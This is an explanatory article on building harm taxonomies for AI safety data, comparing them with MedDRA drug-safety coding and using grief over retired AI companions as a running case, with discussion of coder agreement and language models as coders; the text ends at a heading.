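# How to build harm taxonomies for AI safety data that stay useful as new harms appear

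## What a harm taxonomy does in AI safety work

A harm taxonomy is an organised set of harm categories, with a definition for each category and rules for using it. People who work on AI safety use taxonomies to sort test questions for chatbots, the answers chatbots give, the actions of software agents, and news reports about people whom an AI system has hurt. Taxonomies tend to be short. The one in *AILuminate* (2025), a technical report on a chatbot safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, has 12 categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm.

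AI products and the ways people use them change quickly, so harms appear that don't fit any category in an existing taxonomy. Regulators and drug companies have faced this problem for longer in drug safety. For decades, they have coded reports of side effects, assigning a standard category to each free-text report. Many now use the same terminology, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), and its maintainers publish a new version every six months.

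### Harm, hazard, risk, incident and adverse event

Harm is damage that a person, group, thing or environment has actually suffered. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. In AI safety, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) illustrates these terms with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. That defect is a hazard, even while the car sits in a garage. The risk depends on how often such cars reach a junction with the sun at that angle, and on how badly a collision there would hurt someone. If the car runs the light and hits a pedestrian, the collision is the incident and the injury is the harm. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second and is unhurt, Hoffmann and Frase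 call it a near miss. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies near misses as hazards.

"Adverse event" is a looser term from drug safety. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in force in the European Union since March 2026, defines it as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Under that definition, a passenger's heart attack in the self-driving car would be recorded even if the car drove perfectly. The guideline also treats spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited reports from patients, doctors and others, as suspected drug reactions even when the sender says nothing about cause.

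AI incident records usually have stricter entry requirements than drug safety records. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. They exclude a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, because staff had failed to apply the brakes. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its model struggled to recognise jaywalkers. This rule keeps out harms that AI didn't cause, but someone has to establish the cause before a case can be recorded. Drug safety programmes collect reports first and assess the cause later, which seems the better order for a harm that nobody understands yet.

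Authors also define harm differently. Hoffmann and Frase's "AI harm" includes harm that has not happened but reasonably could, so their term covers part of what the OECD calls a hazard. Anyone comparing totals from two sources needs to check first how each defines harm.

### Three jobs for one list

The first use of a harm taxonomy is to decide which prompts to write for a safety dataset, which is a collection of prompts, responses or actions labelled by harm and used to train or test AI systems. A team that writes its prompts from scratch has no existing set of harmful requests to sample from, so it works through the taxonomy's categories and writes some prompts for each. *AILuminate* describes a benchmark in which a written standard lists the hazards that the prompts must test, and each model gets a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade. A harm without a category gets no prompts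 of its own, so it can't lower any model's grade.

The taxonomy also supplies the labels that a filter learns or enforces. A filter, or guardrail, is a model or rule that checks inputs, outputs or actions against harm categories. The MLCommons evaluator, a testing tool rather than a product filter, depends on labels in the same way. Human annotators provide the ground truth, and a group of fine-tuned language models automates the judgement. A model trained on such labels also learns the small choices in their definitions. For example, the self-harm category covers disordered eating but leaves out smoking and extreme sports, on the ground that people who smoke or climb are not trying to hurt themselves.

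Each prompt may have a single hazard category, but the annotators only decide whether the response is unacceptable under any category, and need not say which. These labels are enough for a filter that blocks or allows responses, but they are a poor basis for saying what kind of harm the unacceptable responses contained.

Counting incidents is the third job. If every incident has a category, an analyst can check whether one kind of harm is growing. The answer depends heavily on who drew up the list and how they found their cases. Hoffmann and Frase compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Both showed a steep rise, but their absolute numbers differed substantially, probably because the two projects define harm and gather cases differently. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) put the OECD's monitor, which uses language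 models to pick incidents out of the news, at over 17,000 incidents, and the crowdsourced AI Incident Database at over 1,600 reports.

These jobs have different requirements for the same list. A team that writes prompts can add a category and fill it within a week. An analyst who counts incidents over several years can't add one without making the earlier counts hard to compare with later ones, and a filter needs new training examples before a new category has any effect.

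### Three ways a fixed list fails

When a new harm appears, cases of it may get no label. The MedDRA version of 1 March 2020, for example, contained no terms for COVID-19 (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025, *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*). MedDRA's maintainers added 68 terms in a special release that April. Until then, a coder with a report of the disease had no correct term to choose, but could at least see that one was missing.

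Forcing the case into the nearest category is worse, because the record then looks complete. For example, Sharma and colleagues examined the internal study reports for four antidepressants. According to *Duty to Warn*, a paper defending the US warning about suicidality on these drugs, some events were labelled "emotional lability" or "worsening depression" although the narrative plainly described a suicide attempt. Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, researchers who reanalysed that trial obtained the original case forms for 34% of its 275 participants and moved some events from "mood lability" to "suicidality". They concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety, although the first publication had implied both.

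Putting a new harm in an old category damages the record in the same way, although suicide was not a new harm and a fixed list did not cause the problem here. The count for a mild category rises slightly, the serious problem doesn't show up in the record, and only someone who goes back to the original text can discover it.

The third failure is that cases disappear into a residual category, a label such as "other" for cases that fit nowhere else. Hoffmann and Frase sensibly include one because new types of harm keep emerging. The label preserves each case but doesn't show when, say, fifty of them resemble one another. In the data of Rowe and colleagues, 21,629 of about 575,000 posts about AI harms ended up in "Other", more than in cybersecurity (14,181) or intellectual property (9,157). The total alone doesn't show whether those posts are noise or early signs of a new type of harm.

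### A case to keep in mind: grief for an AI companion

Some people talk to a chatbot every day for months, become attached to it, and grieve when the company changes or withdraws the model. Rowe and colleagues built a taxonomy from Reddit posts and found 8,477 posts of this kind between January 2025 and June 2026, about 1.5% of their collection. They named the category "Grief from AI Companion Discontinuation or Persona Drift". Persona drift means that the product still exists but its character has changed, typically after an update.

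The posts came in bursts, and the first large one followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when it withdrew GPT-4o. Many users experienced this as losing someone familiar rather than as an upgrade. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a while. The second large burst followed the model's permanent retirement in February 2026. Smaller bursts coincided with changes at Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models in April and May 2026.

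Users described the loss in different ways. One wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, that "my grief lives in a little corner of my heart". Another rejected the idea of an "AI friend" but missed the old model's tone and wanted the right to choose it. The figures count posts, not people, and a language model assigned the categories. They show that many users described distress after identifiable product changes, but not how many became ill.

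De Freitas and Cohen describe distress at service changes as one of the emotional risks of companion apps. Rowe and colleagues cite them but found no direct equivalent of this risk in any expert taxonomy they reviewed, so it is unclear where a coder would have put such a case.

A user's grief at losing a chatbot could count as an incident under the OECD definitions, because Perset and Aranda include psychological harm in harm to health. It would then be in the same class as a broken leg. The taxonomy that Hoffmann and Frase made for the AI Incident Database records only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They acknowledge that it leaves out psychological harm, so the case gets no label. If the Reddit taxonomy had no grief category, a coder would have several near fits, such as dependency on AI, unilateral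 changes to a service, or updates that break existing features. Choosing dependency would treat the grief as a problem with the user's habits, while choosing broken features would treat it as a bug. Neither label would lead a company to the remedies that Rowe and colleagues think would help, which include advance notice, gradual retirement and a readable copy of old chats.

### The drug-safety chain and the origin of MedDRA

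*How to interact with medical terminologies?* describes how specialists in drug safety, or pharmacovigilance, analyse reactions that patients and health professionals report to authorities or to the company that sells the drug. They code the reports, group them, look for signals of possible harm and act on those signals.

Under the EMA guideline, a valid report needs at least an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect product, and an adverse event or a related observation such as an overdose. Someone then codes the report. Australia's regulator, the TGA, for example, assigns MedDRA terms before a report enters its database of medicine reports, according to its page *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)*. Next, analysts group related codes, because precise coding scatters similar cases over many terms. *A case report*, a paper on grouping the terms for drug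 reactions, explains that when there are many terms with too few connections between them, the data under each term become sparse and signals are harder to detect.

A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and that warrants investigation. After COVID-19 vaccinations began, analysts gathered reports of blood clots using a saved search, which is a maintained list of terms for one medical problem. According to O'Hare and colleagues, the search helped analysts detect and assess a rare combination of clotting and low platelet counts after certain vaccines. The last step is action, which may be a new warning on the packaging.

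The terminologies before MedDRA served this chain badly. European organisations mostly paired WHO-ART, the World Health Organization's list of adverse reactions, with a general classification of diseases, the ICD-9. Americans paired COSTART, from the Food and Drug Administration, with their own version of the ICD-9, and Japan had its own adaptations. MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024) lists what went wrong:

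- The terms for data entry were too coarse, so coders lost detail at the very first step.
- Some hierarchies had too few levels, which left analysts little choice between narrow and broad searches.
- Some allowed retrieval along one axis only, an axis being one independent way of classifying the same event. On such a list, a liver infection filed under the liver would not come up in a search for infections.
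- They handled syndromes poorly. A syndrome is a set of signs that together point to one condition, and a list that treats each sign separately has no good place for the whole.

Organisations with enough money wrote their own terminologies to fix these faults, which added more incompatible lists. A single drug's data might be coded in ICD during trials and in WHO-ART or COSTART after approval. Converting between them took time and could lose or distort data.

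In October 1994 the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards, made a shared terminology one of its projects. Its working group started from the British regulator's existing list. The group had to give its sponsors a terminology with agreed content and structure, and an agreed framework for maintaining it. The council approved version 2.0 in July 1997, and the new maintenance organisation, the MSSO, released its first version, 2.1, in March 1999. *The medical dictionary for regulatory activities (MedDRA)* (1999) presents MedDRA as one terminology for use both before and after a medicine goes on sale.

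AI safety today looks much like drug safety before 1994. Developers test a model against one set of categories before release, and other people sort incidents afterwards using another. By 2023, the AI Incident Database alone had three taxonomies, according to Hoffmann and Frase. One possible solution is a single list for both phases, like MedDRA in drug safety.

### Before and after the effect

MedDRA could serve both in trials and after approval because the typical code in each phase records an effect that has happened to a patient, such as nausea, a clot or an infection. There are exceptions, such as reports of medication errors that someone caught in time.

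Most AI safety labels judge a text or an action before it has any effect. *AILuminate* states that the MLCommons taxonomy applies to hazardous content in responses and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". Under the taxonomy's rule for medical, legal and financial advice, for example, a response passes if it carries a suitable disclaimer anywhere in the text. That label is correct even if a user follows wrong medical advice in the response and falls ill. A response that helps someone make nerve gas is a violation even if the reader never uses it.

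Nobody can convert a count of violations into a count of harms without knowing what users did next. AI safety teams can adopt drug safety's methods for defining, grouping and revising categories fairly directly without that knowledge. Drug safety's methods for finding signals depend on it, so they have a natural use only where AI records describe real effects on people.

In the companion case, withdrawing the old model hurt its users, even though every reply it gave may have been acceptable under all 12 categories. A benchmark that judges one prompt and one response at a time could not have detected this harm. Finding it required someone to think ahead about what retiring the model would do, or to listen to the users afterwards.

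## Assigning a category to a report

People who report a harm use their own words. *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* (Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues, 2018) reviewed entries from PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients record their symptoms. The wording ranged from "intercostal neuralgia" to "balance problems" and "zombie mommy". To count such reports, someone must first decide which ones describe the same thing. MedDRA handles this at its two lowest levels.

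### Entry terms and preferred terms

A coder chooses the entry term closest to what the reporter wrote. MedDRA calls entry terms "lowest level terms". Every entry term leads to exactly one preferred term, the concept that analysts usually count. In the guide from MedDRA MSSO, for example, the entry term "Joint inflammation" leads to the preferred term "Arthritis". Each preferred term also has an identical entry term, so a doctor who writes "arthritis" and a patient who writes "joint inflammation" add to the same count. The coder chooses only the entry term, which determines the preferred term and the broader groups above it.

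Many entry terms differ only in spelling or form, such as "Diarrhea" and "Diarrhoea". Others add detail, such as "Bruising of face" and "Bruising of leg". Both of these lead to "Contusion", so analysts can count all contusions together and still look up the part of the body if they need it. MedDRA's maintainers can therefore add new wordings without changing what analysts count.

*Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* (2022) describes how researchers pooled the data of 28 statin trials. They coded nearly 1.2 million adverse events using version 20.0 of MedDRA, which had 77,248 entry terms and 22,499 preferred terms. A program first looked for exact matches. Where it found none, people corrected typing errors and word order, then coded what remained by hand, following a written guide. At least two people coded each event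 and discussed any differences. They didn't know which treatment a patient had received, so they couldn't have given milder names to the harms in one group.

Coders can also make mistakes when they can't see how the levels are linked. At PatientsLikeMe, someone coded "irrational emotions" with the entry term "Mixed disturbance of conduct and emotions", which sounds reasonable but leads to the preferred term "Antisocial behavior". The coding screen had shown only the entry term. Software for coding AI harms should show both terms.

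An AI taxonomy could use the same two levels. "They killed my companion", "she's not herself since the update" and "I miss the old model" could all be entry terms for a preferred term such as "grief over an AI companion". When users invent slang, the maintainer adds an entry term, and the old counts remain comparable with new ones. Rowe and colleagues came close to this in their Reddit study. Their language model reduced posts to short phrases and merged those phrases to build the taxonomy, but it then assigned each post to a category without an entry term in between.

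### Rules for writing the terms

Each MedDRA term should stand for one concept. MedDRA's maintainers inherited "Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea" from an older list, linked it to "Vomiting" and closed it to new coding. An old report under that term therefore counts as vomiting, and a search for diarrhoea by preferred term misses it. PatientsLikeMe had a similar category, "Nausea and vomiting", which it retired after the review by Brajovic and colleagues because the nausea was getting lost. The MLCommons category for suicide and self-harm has the same weakness, since a model's grade on it doesn't show which of the two the model handled badly.

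MedDRA also keeps severity out of its terms, except where the degree is part of the concept. Mild and severe cases of the same harm are then counted together, and severity can be recorded in its own field. The maintainers treat "failure" and "insufficiency" as synonyms for the heart, liver, lungs and kidneys, although they know some users read "insufficiency" as milder.

Rowe and colleagues recorded severity separately, as high, moderate or low. However, the largest of their taxonomy's 47 subcategories, with 99,458 posts, is "Low-Severity Annoyances and Minor Inconveniences". This name describes how bad the problem was but gives almost no information about what went wrong. If a chatbot forgets a conversation, the user's post about it could go in this category or in the one for memory failures, depending on how annoyed the user sounds. The category is unnecessary because a severity field already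 records how bad the problem was.

MedDRA flags vague, ambiguous and outdated entry terms as "non-current". Coders should no longer choose them, but the terms stay in MedDRA so that analysts can read old records. An AI team could do the same with labels like "inappropriate content", which coders will understand in different ways.

For vague reports, MedDRA has entry terms marked "not otherwise specified" (NOS), such as "Headache NOS", which mean that the reporter gave no further detail. Coders should use a more specific term, such as "Cluster headaches", whenever the report supports one. The maintainers moved all NOS terms down to the entry level, so none is counted as a separate concept, and they have accepted no new ones since version 6.1.

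AI taxonomies often have a single "other" category for reports that don't fit elsewhere, which mixes two kinds of report. A post like "this AI ruined my month" has too little information to code. A detailed account of a harm that nobody has seen before may have plenty of information and still fit no existing category. Separate labels would be better, because only the detailed account is a reason to consider a new category.

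### How often coders agree

There is little evidence on how reliable drug-safety coding is. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, searched the literature and found one study that compared coders. In that study, by Toneatti and colleagues, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events from a clinical trial. They chose different preferred terms for 32 events (12%). They differed on only about 5% at higher levels of the hierarchy, which means many of the conflicting terms were at least related.

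A medical committee also checked the codes and judged that 13% of the events were coded inaccurately. The figure was still 8% among events the coders had found easy, so a coder's confidence is a poor guide to which codes need checking.

Brajovic and colleagues report a much better result, with an expert from the US Food and Drug Administration accepting 97% of 3,234 codes. But the expert was reviewing codes that had already been assigned. Accepting a reasonable code is easier than choosing the same one independently, so the 97% doesn't show that two coders would agree that often. The review was still good at finding omissions. For example, one patient had described "stumbling, falling and tripping" along with slow thinking and memory trouble, and the codes had left out the falls.

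Raw percentages have another problem. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of labels at random, without reading them. They will agree about 90% of the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract this kind of agreement. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, gives the usual formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

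Statisticians estimate $P_e$, the agreement expected by chance, in different ways, and the choice can affect the agreement score more than the data do. Cohen's kappa multiplies the two reviewers' rates for each answer and adds the products. Gwet's AC1 uses the reviewers' average rates instead, and its $P_e$ is low when one answer dominates. For a yes-or-no question, AC1 sets $P_e = 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of "yes" answers.

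Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 differed widely in a small check by Rowe and colleagues. Two researchers judged whether the model had rated severity correctly in eight posts, and they agreed on seven. The published figures imply that one researcher approved all eight ratings and the other approved seven. Cohen's $P_e$ is then 1 × 7/8, or 0.875, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Gwet's $P_e$ is only 0.117, which gives an AC1 of 0.858. A reader who saw only one of these coefficients would badly misjudge the result.

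In a larger check of the harm categories in the same paper, the researchers each reviewed 60 posts, to which the model had given 129 labels, and decided whether all, some or none of each post's labels were correct. They gave the same answer for 71.7% of the posts. Cohen's kappa was 0.309 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.645. These figures imply that Cohen's method put chance agreement at about 59% and Gwet's at about 20%. The researchers prefer AC1 because most of the labels were correct, which makes kappa unreliable. But the low kappa suggests that they often disagreed about which posts contained a wrong label, and a taxonomy's maintainer most needs to know about those posts.

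After discussion, the researchers accepted 89.2% of the labels, or about 115 of 129. That is a good result for a model choosing among 59 labels. The figure measures precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, so it doesn't count categories the model missed. The sample also has only about two labels per category, which is too few to show whether the grief category is reliable.

### Language models as coders

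MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested language models against labels people had already assigned. Two reviewers with a background in AI research independently read reports of 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database and classified each incident under five taxonomies: severity, legal risk level, cause, and a broad and a narrow type of risk. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels. Eight language models classified the same incidents from the same instructions.

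The reviewers rated the severity of ten types of harm in each incident, but their agreement was low, at 0.31 on a version of kappa for ordered scales that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. A separate severity field keeps severity out of the categories, but the ratings in that field may still be unreliable.

The models did worst on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, which range from minimal to unacceptable. The reviewers scored 0.56 there, while four of the eight models scored below zero against the consensus, which is worse than chance. Of the errors, 57% were too low and 43% too high, so a simple correction wouldn't have fixed them. Every model beat the human baseline on cause. On the 24 narrow risk types, the models that fell short of the baseline missed it by about one incident.

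MIT concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline, but it measured the two differently, in a way that favours the models. The baseline is how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, while a model's accuracy is how often it agreed with their consensus. Suppose the reviewers disagree on 3 incidents out of 10 and adopt one reviewer's answer each time. The baseline is then 70%, but the average reviewer matches the consensus 85% of the time. A model that matches it 75% of the time would beat the baseline but be less accurate than the average reviewer.

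Other studies have found that models agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, kappa was 0.76 between two annotators, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), kappa for injuries involving autonomous vehicles averaged 0.56 between people and 0.69 between the model and people. That paper calls its test a sanity check because the test had few raters and used a single run of one model. It also sets aside one case of perfect agreement between the model and a person, since that person may have seen the model's labels.

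These results are a fair argument for letting models do most of the coding, especially where nobody has time to read thousands of reports, but they don't show that the categories are sound. If people can't agree on what a category means, a model can match the human level of agreement and still be of little use. A model's answers can also vary between runs. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, and the share of identical answers ranged from 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

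### One report under three definitions

Many of these disagreements probably come from the category definitions. Suppose a woman writes that she talked to the same chatbot character every night for a year. After an update, the character answered in a flat tone and stopped using her nickname. She has cried every day since and can't sleep. Here are three categories that could fit her report, each with the kind of short definition a team might write in an afternoon.

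| Category and definition | Why one coder would use it | Why another would not |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm: distress caused by an AI system | She cries every day and can't sleep | The company's decision caused the distress, and the chatbot's replies were harmless |
| Emotional dependency: an unhealthy attachment to an AI system | She talked to it every night for a year | Grief after a loss is normal, and she mentions no problem before the update |
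| Harmful service change: a loss caused by a change to an AI product | Her distress began with the update | She lost no money, data or features |

Every coder in the table has read the definitions correctly. More training wouldn't make them agree, because the definitions don't specify what counts as a cause, an unhealthy attachment or a loss.

Rowe and colleagues told their model to write definitions with three parts: the mechanism that triggers the harm, its impact on the user, and the boundary with neighbouring categories. For companion grief, the mechanism is an update, a model's retirement or a ban that erases a character or its history. The impact is grief, depression and a sense of abandonment. The boundary is the user's attachment to the character, which separates the category from ordinary data loss.

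This definition settles most of the arguments in the table. An update counts as a trigger even if every reply was harmless. Grief counts as an impact, so the woman doesn't need to have lost money. A report from a user who is only annoyed about losing a year of chat logs belongs in another category.

It doesn't settle the argument about dependency. The study's dependency category covers attachment to a chatbot, including withdrawal symptoms when the user is separated from it, which could easily describe this woman. That category excludes only general frustration, the grief category excludes only loss of data, and neither definition mentions the other category. The model could avoid the choice by assigning both labels, but that would make both counts harder to interpret.

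It would help to add a sentence to each definition, such as "Use dependency only if the report describes compulsive use or neglect of other parts of life; otherwise use grief." MedDRA's coding manual similarly recommends that coders not infer a diagnosis from symptoms. The woman reported grief, so a coder who chose dependency would be adding a diagnosis.

That principle has a drawback, which Schroll and colleagues illustrate with self-harm. Under the manual, coders record "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration unless the report clearly states that she intended suicide. This makes coding more consistent but suicide attempts harder to find. A similarly strict rule for dependency would undercount it, because few people describe their own use as compulsive.

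None of these studies compared short and long definitions on the same reports, so the benefit of the three-part form is plausible but unproven. The closest evidence comes from MIT, where a team tried five clarifications of the instructions after the models failed on the EU risk levels. Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed the clarifications after reading the models' reasoning. With all five in place, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. But the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The team plans to hold back a separate set of incidents for later checks.

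Disagreement can also show where a boundary is missing. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a list of security risks for software built on language models. Three models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or "out of scope", which counted as a correct answer for harms the list was never meant to cover. The study treats incidents the models disagreed on as ambiguous and shows which pairs of categories they confused. A team could run this test on grief and dependency before asking people to code anything. People would still need to check the cases where the models agree, since three models can make the same mistake.

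### Whether fine categories are worth keeping

Keeping only a few broad categories would lower the measured disagreement between coders without resolving it. In the MedDRA comparison, disagreement fell from 12% to about 5% at a higher level of the hierarchy because the broader groups didn't record the coders' different views of what had happened to the patients. Schroll and colleagues give the example of "gastrointestinal events", a group that may contain both nausea and bleeding ulcers.

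The Reddit taxonomy puts grief and dependency in the same broad category, "Psychological Distress and Emotional Harm", along with self-harm crises and anxiety about losing one's job to AI. Two coders who disagree about whether the woman's report describes grief or dependency would still assign it to that category. But a company that saw only the category's total wouldn't know whether to give more notice before retiring a model or to discourage people from using it all night.

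Short lists don't guarantee agreement either. In MIT's pilot, the reviewers did badly on severity and the models did badly on the legal risk levels, though both scales are short. The models did much better on the list of 24 risk types. Toneatti's coders agreed on 88% of events while choosing from thousands of preferred terms in MedDRA. These studies are small and use different measures, but they suggest that the kind of judgement a category requires matters more than the length of the list.

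The case against fine categories is stronger when the goal is to count harms. Schroll and colleagues point out that random coding errors make a real link between a drug and a harm look weaker, so analysts may miss it. Coders may also scatter similar cases across categories, since they could put insomnia under 11 different preferred terms. A small rise in a category that coders apply inconsistently is therefore weak evidence that the harm is growing.

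That is a reason to be careful about which counts to publish, but a poor reason to collect less detail. An analyst can merge fine codes at any time, but can split a broad code only by going back to the original reports, if they still exist. The sensible course is to store the reporter's own words, the fine code and each coder's first answer, and to publish counts at the finest level where agreement is good enough for the decision at hand. That might mean coding companion grief and dependency separately, but publishing one combined figure until someone has tested the boundary between them.

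## Arranging categories so that they can be combined

An analyst who wants to know whether a drug damages the liver can't look up every relevant preferred term one at a time. MedDRA therefore groups related preferred terms into "high level terms", those into "high level group terms", and those into "system organ classes". Version 13 had 18,209 preferred terms, 1,688 high level terms, 332 high level group terms and 26 system organ classes (Dupuch et al., 2014, *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*). There are now 27 classes.

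### Classes by cause, place and purpose

Most of the 27 classes group terms by the part of the body where a problem appears, such as "Gastrointestinal disorders". But "Infections and infestations" groups them by cause, and "Surgical and medical procedures" by purpose. Two classes follow none of these principles. "Social circumstances" contains facts about the patient, such as foreign travel or a bereavement, and "Product issues" contains faults in the product.

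Classes like these overlap. Hepatitis B, for example, is both a liver disease and an infection. MedDRA's maintainers can put a preferred term in as many classes as they think appropriate, though only one route can connect the term to each class.

Because of this overlap, an analyst who added up all the classes would count each report of hepatitis B twice. To prevent this, the maintainers give every preferred term one primary class. Tables that cover all classes show each term only under its primary class, while a search within a single class also finds the terms for which that class is secondary.

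The primary class is normally the part of the body where the disease mainly appears. MedDRA MSSO makes exceptions for congenital conditions, tumours and infections, each of which has its own primary class. If a disease fits more than one of these, they take priority in that order, so a congenital teratoma, a tumour present from birth, has the congenital class as its primary class. The exceptions make signals easier to spot. If a drug weakened patients' immune systems, for instance, their lung, skin and bladder infections would all appear in the same part of a routine table.

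The choice of primary class matters because analysts may ignore the others. *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*, an analysis of reports about a psoriasis drug, counted each term only in its primary class. An AI safety team with overlapping categories should expect its readers to do the same. Suppose a criminal clones someone's voice to trick a relative into sending money. A bank would probably want that incident under fraud, and a company that sells voice software would want it under impersonation, so the team has to decide who its summary table is for.

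In MedDRA the entry term fixes all the classes, so two coders who pick the same term can't disagree about where it belongs.

The maintainers say that MedDRA "was not developed as a formal classification or taxonomy". In a formal taxonomy, each level divides the one above it by a consistent rule. MedDRA's levels are more specific in some classes than in others, and some placements are conventions. For example, the chest wall counts as part of the muscles and skeleton, but the abdominal wall counts as part of the digestive system. The maintainers argue that a medical terminology has to be pragmatic and reflect medical practice. That seems the right priority, since analysts use MedDRA to find cases, and a tidier tree could easily separate cases that doctors think of together.

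### Why the middle levels are uneven

Searching by a single high level term doesn't work well for reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who want to find reports of abdominal pain, as Proestel, Popat and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*. The relevant preferred terms belong to at least two high level terms. One of these, "Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms not elsewhere classified", is a residual category that also contains hiccups and breath odour.

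Grouping unrelated terms can hide a real effect. Suppose a drug doubles the number of trial patients with abdominal pain from 20 to 40, while 200 patients in each arm have other complaints from the same group. The group's total rises by only 9%, from 220 to 240.

The middle levels are uneven because the maintainers built them on several principles. A high level term may group terms by anatomy, disease process, cause or function. It also includes terms from only one class, so a condition that affects several organs may have no group.

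Bousquet, Souvignet and colleagues (2019), in *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms*, give the example of acute kidney failure, which may be recorded under "renal impairment", "blood creatinine abnormal" or "dialysis". The last two are a test result and a procedure, and MedDRA's classes for tests and procedures have no links to other classes. An analyst who searches only the class for kidney disorders will therefore miss reports recorded under those two terms. Similarly, according to *How to interact with medical terminologies?*, MedDRA has no link between a heart attack and "Troponin T increased", a blood result that often indicates one.

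An AI taxonomy could easily develop this gap if it had one branch for what users report and another for what system logs show.

### Saved searches

Experts can build a saved search, like the one for blood clots after COVID-19 vaccination, from terms anywhere in MedDRA's hierarchy. The terms keep their places there, and a term can be in several searches. Dupuch and colleagues describe a search for angioedema, or swelling under the skin, that takes terms from the immune, skin and eye classes. MedDRA had 84 such searches in 2010 and 109 in version 24.1. In 2010 they ranged from 47 terms, for disorders of the white of the eye, to 8,036, for cancers.

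The FDA has written another 104 for its own reviews of clinical trials, with the help of more than 80 medical reviewers. Each has a narrow and a broad version. A narrow term means the problem has very probably occurred, while a broad term only suggests it. For depression, the narrow list includes "Major depression" and "Depression postoperative", and the broad list adds "Crying", "Apathy" and "Suicide attempt". A narrow term doesn't have to name the problem. "Aortic rupture" is in the narrow search for haemorrhage because a ruptured aorta always bleeds.

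Proestel and colleagues don't expect a broad result to lead directly to regulatory action, but it may prompt a reviewer to ask for more information. Four of the FDA's searches also have rules that combine evidence, such as several vague symptoms in the same patient or a symptom with a laboratory result.

Saved searches would suit the companion case. A narrow search would cover only the category for grief over an AI companion. A broad one would add categories that nearly fit, such as dependency and unilateral changes to a service. If the broad count jumped in the week after a model was retired and the narrow count didn't, someone should read the posts.

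Whoever writes a search must also decide whether to leave out cases that seem to have another cause. MedDRA's search for acute pancreatitis excludes alcoholic pancreatitis, but the FDA's search for pancreatitis includes it. Proestel and colleagues give several reasons for including it. A doctor may wrongly blame alcohol, and a patient whose pancreas is already damaged may be more vulnerable to the drug. A new drug may also cause harm in a way that no earlier drug did.

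The same reasoning applies to AI. A search for psychological harm that left out users with a history of depression would miss some of the people a chatbot is most likely to hurt.

Saved searches depend on expert judgement. Bousquet and colleagues point out that two groups of experts could choose different terms for the same problem, and that either could miss important ones. They propose giving each term a formal definition and using software to assemble the groups of terms. Hepatitis B, for example, is defined by its site (the liver), type of damage (inflammation) and cause (the hepatitis B virus). A search of these definitions for bleeding in the upper digestive tract found 27 terms, including "Erosive duodenitis", whose name doesn't mention bleeding.

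In a small pilot, eight people used this method to select terms for five conditions. Precision was 27% higher and recall 34% higher than with the ordinary MedDRA browser, so people picked fewer wrong terms and missed fewer right ones. But the researchers took most definitions from another medical terminology, SNOMED CT, which had matches for only about half of MedDRA's terms above the entry level. Writing the rest by hand took a lot of work, which wouldn't be a problem for an AI taxonomy with only 60 categories to define.

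Software can also propose terms without relying on formal definitions. The system in *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) converts terms into numerical vectors and ranks preferred terms by how close they are to the search topic. Someone with medical knowledge should still decide, for example, whether crying belongs in a search for depression.

Which terms belong in a group also depends on the group's purpose. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* proposes making drug labels easier to read with groups that contain only near-synonyms, and states that these groups should not be used to detect safety signals.

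### Whether groups detect more than single terms

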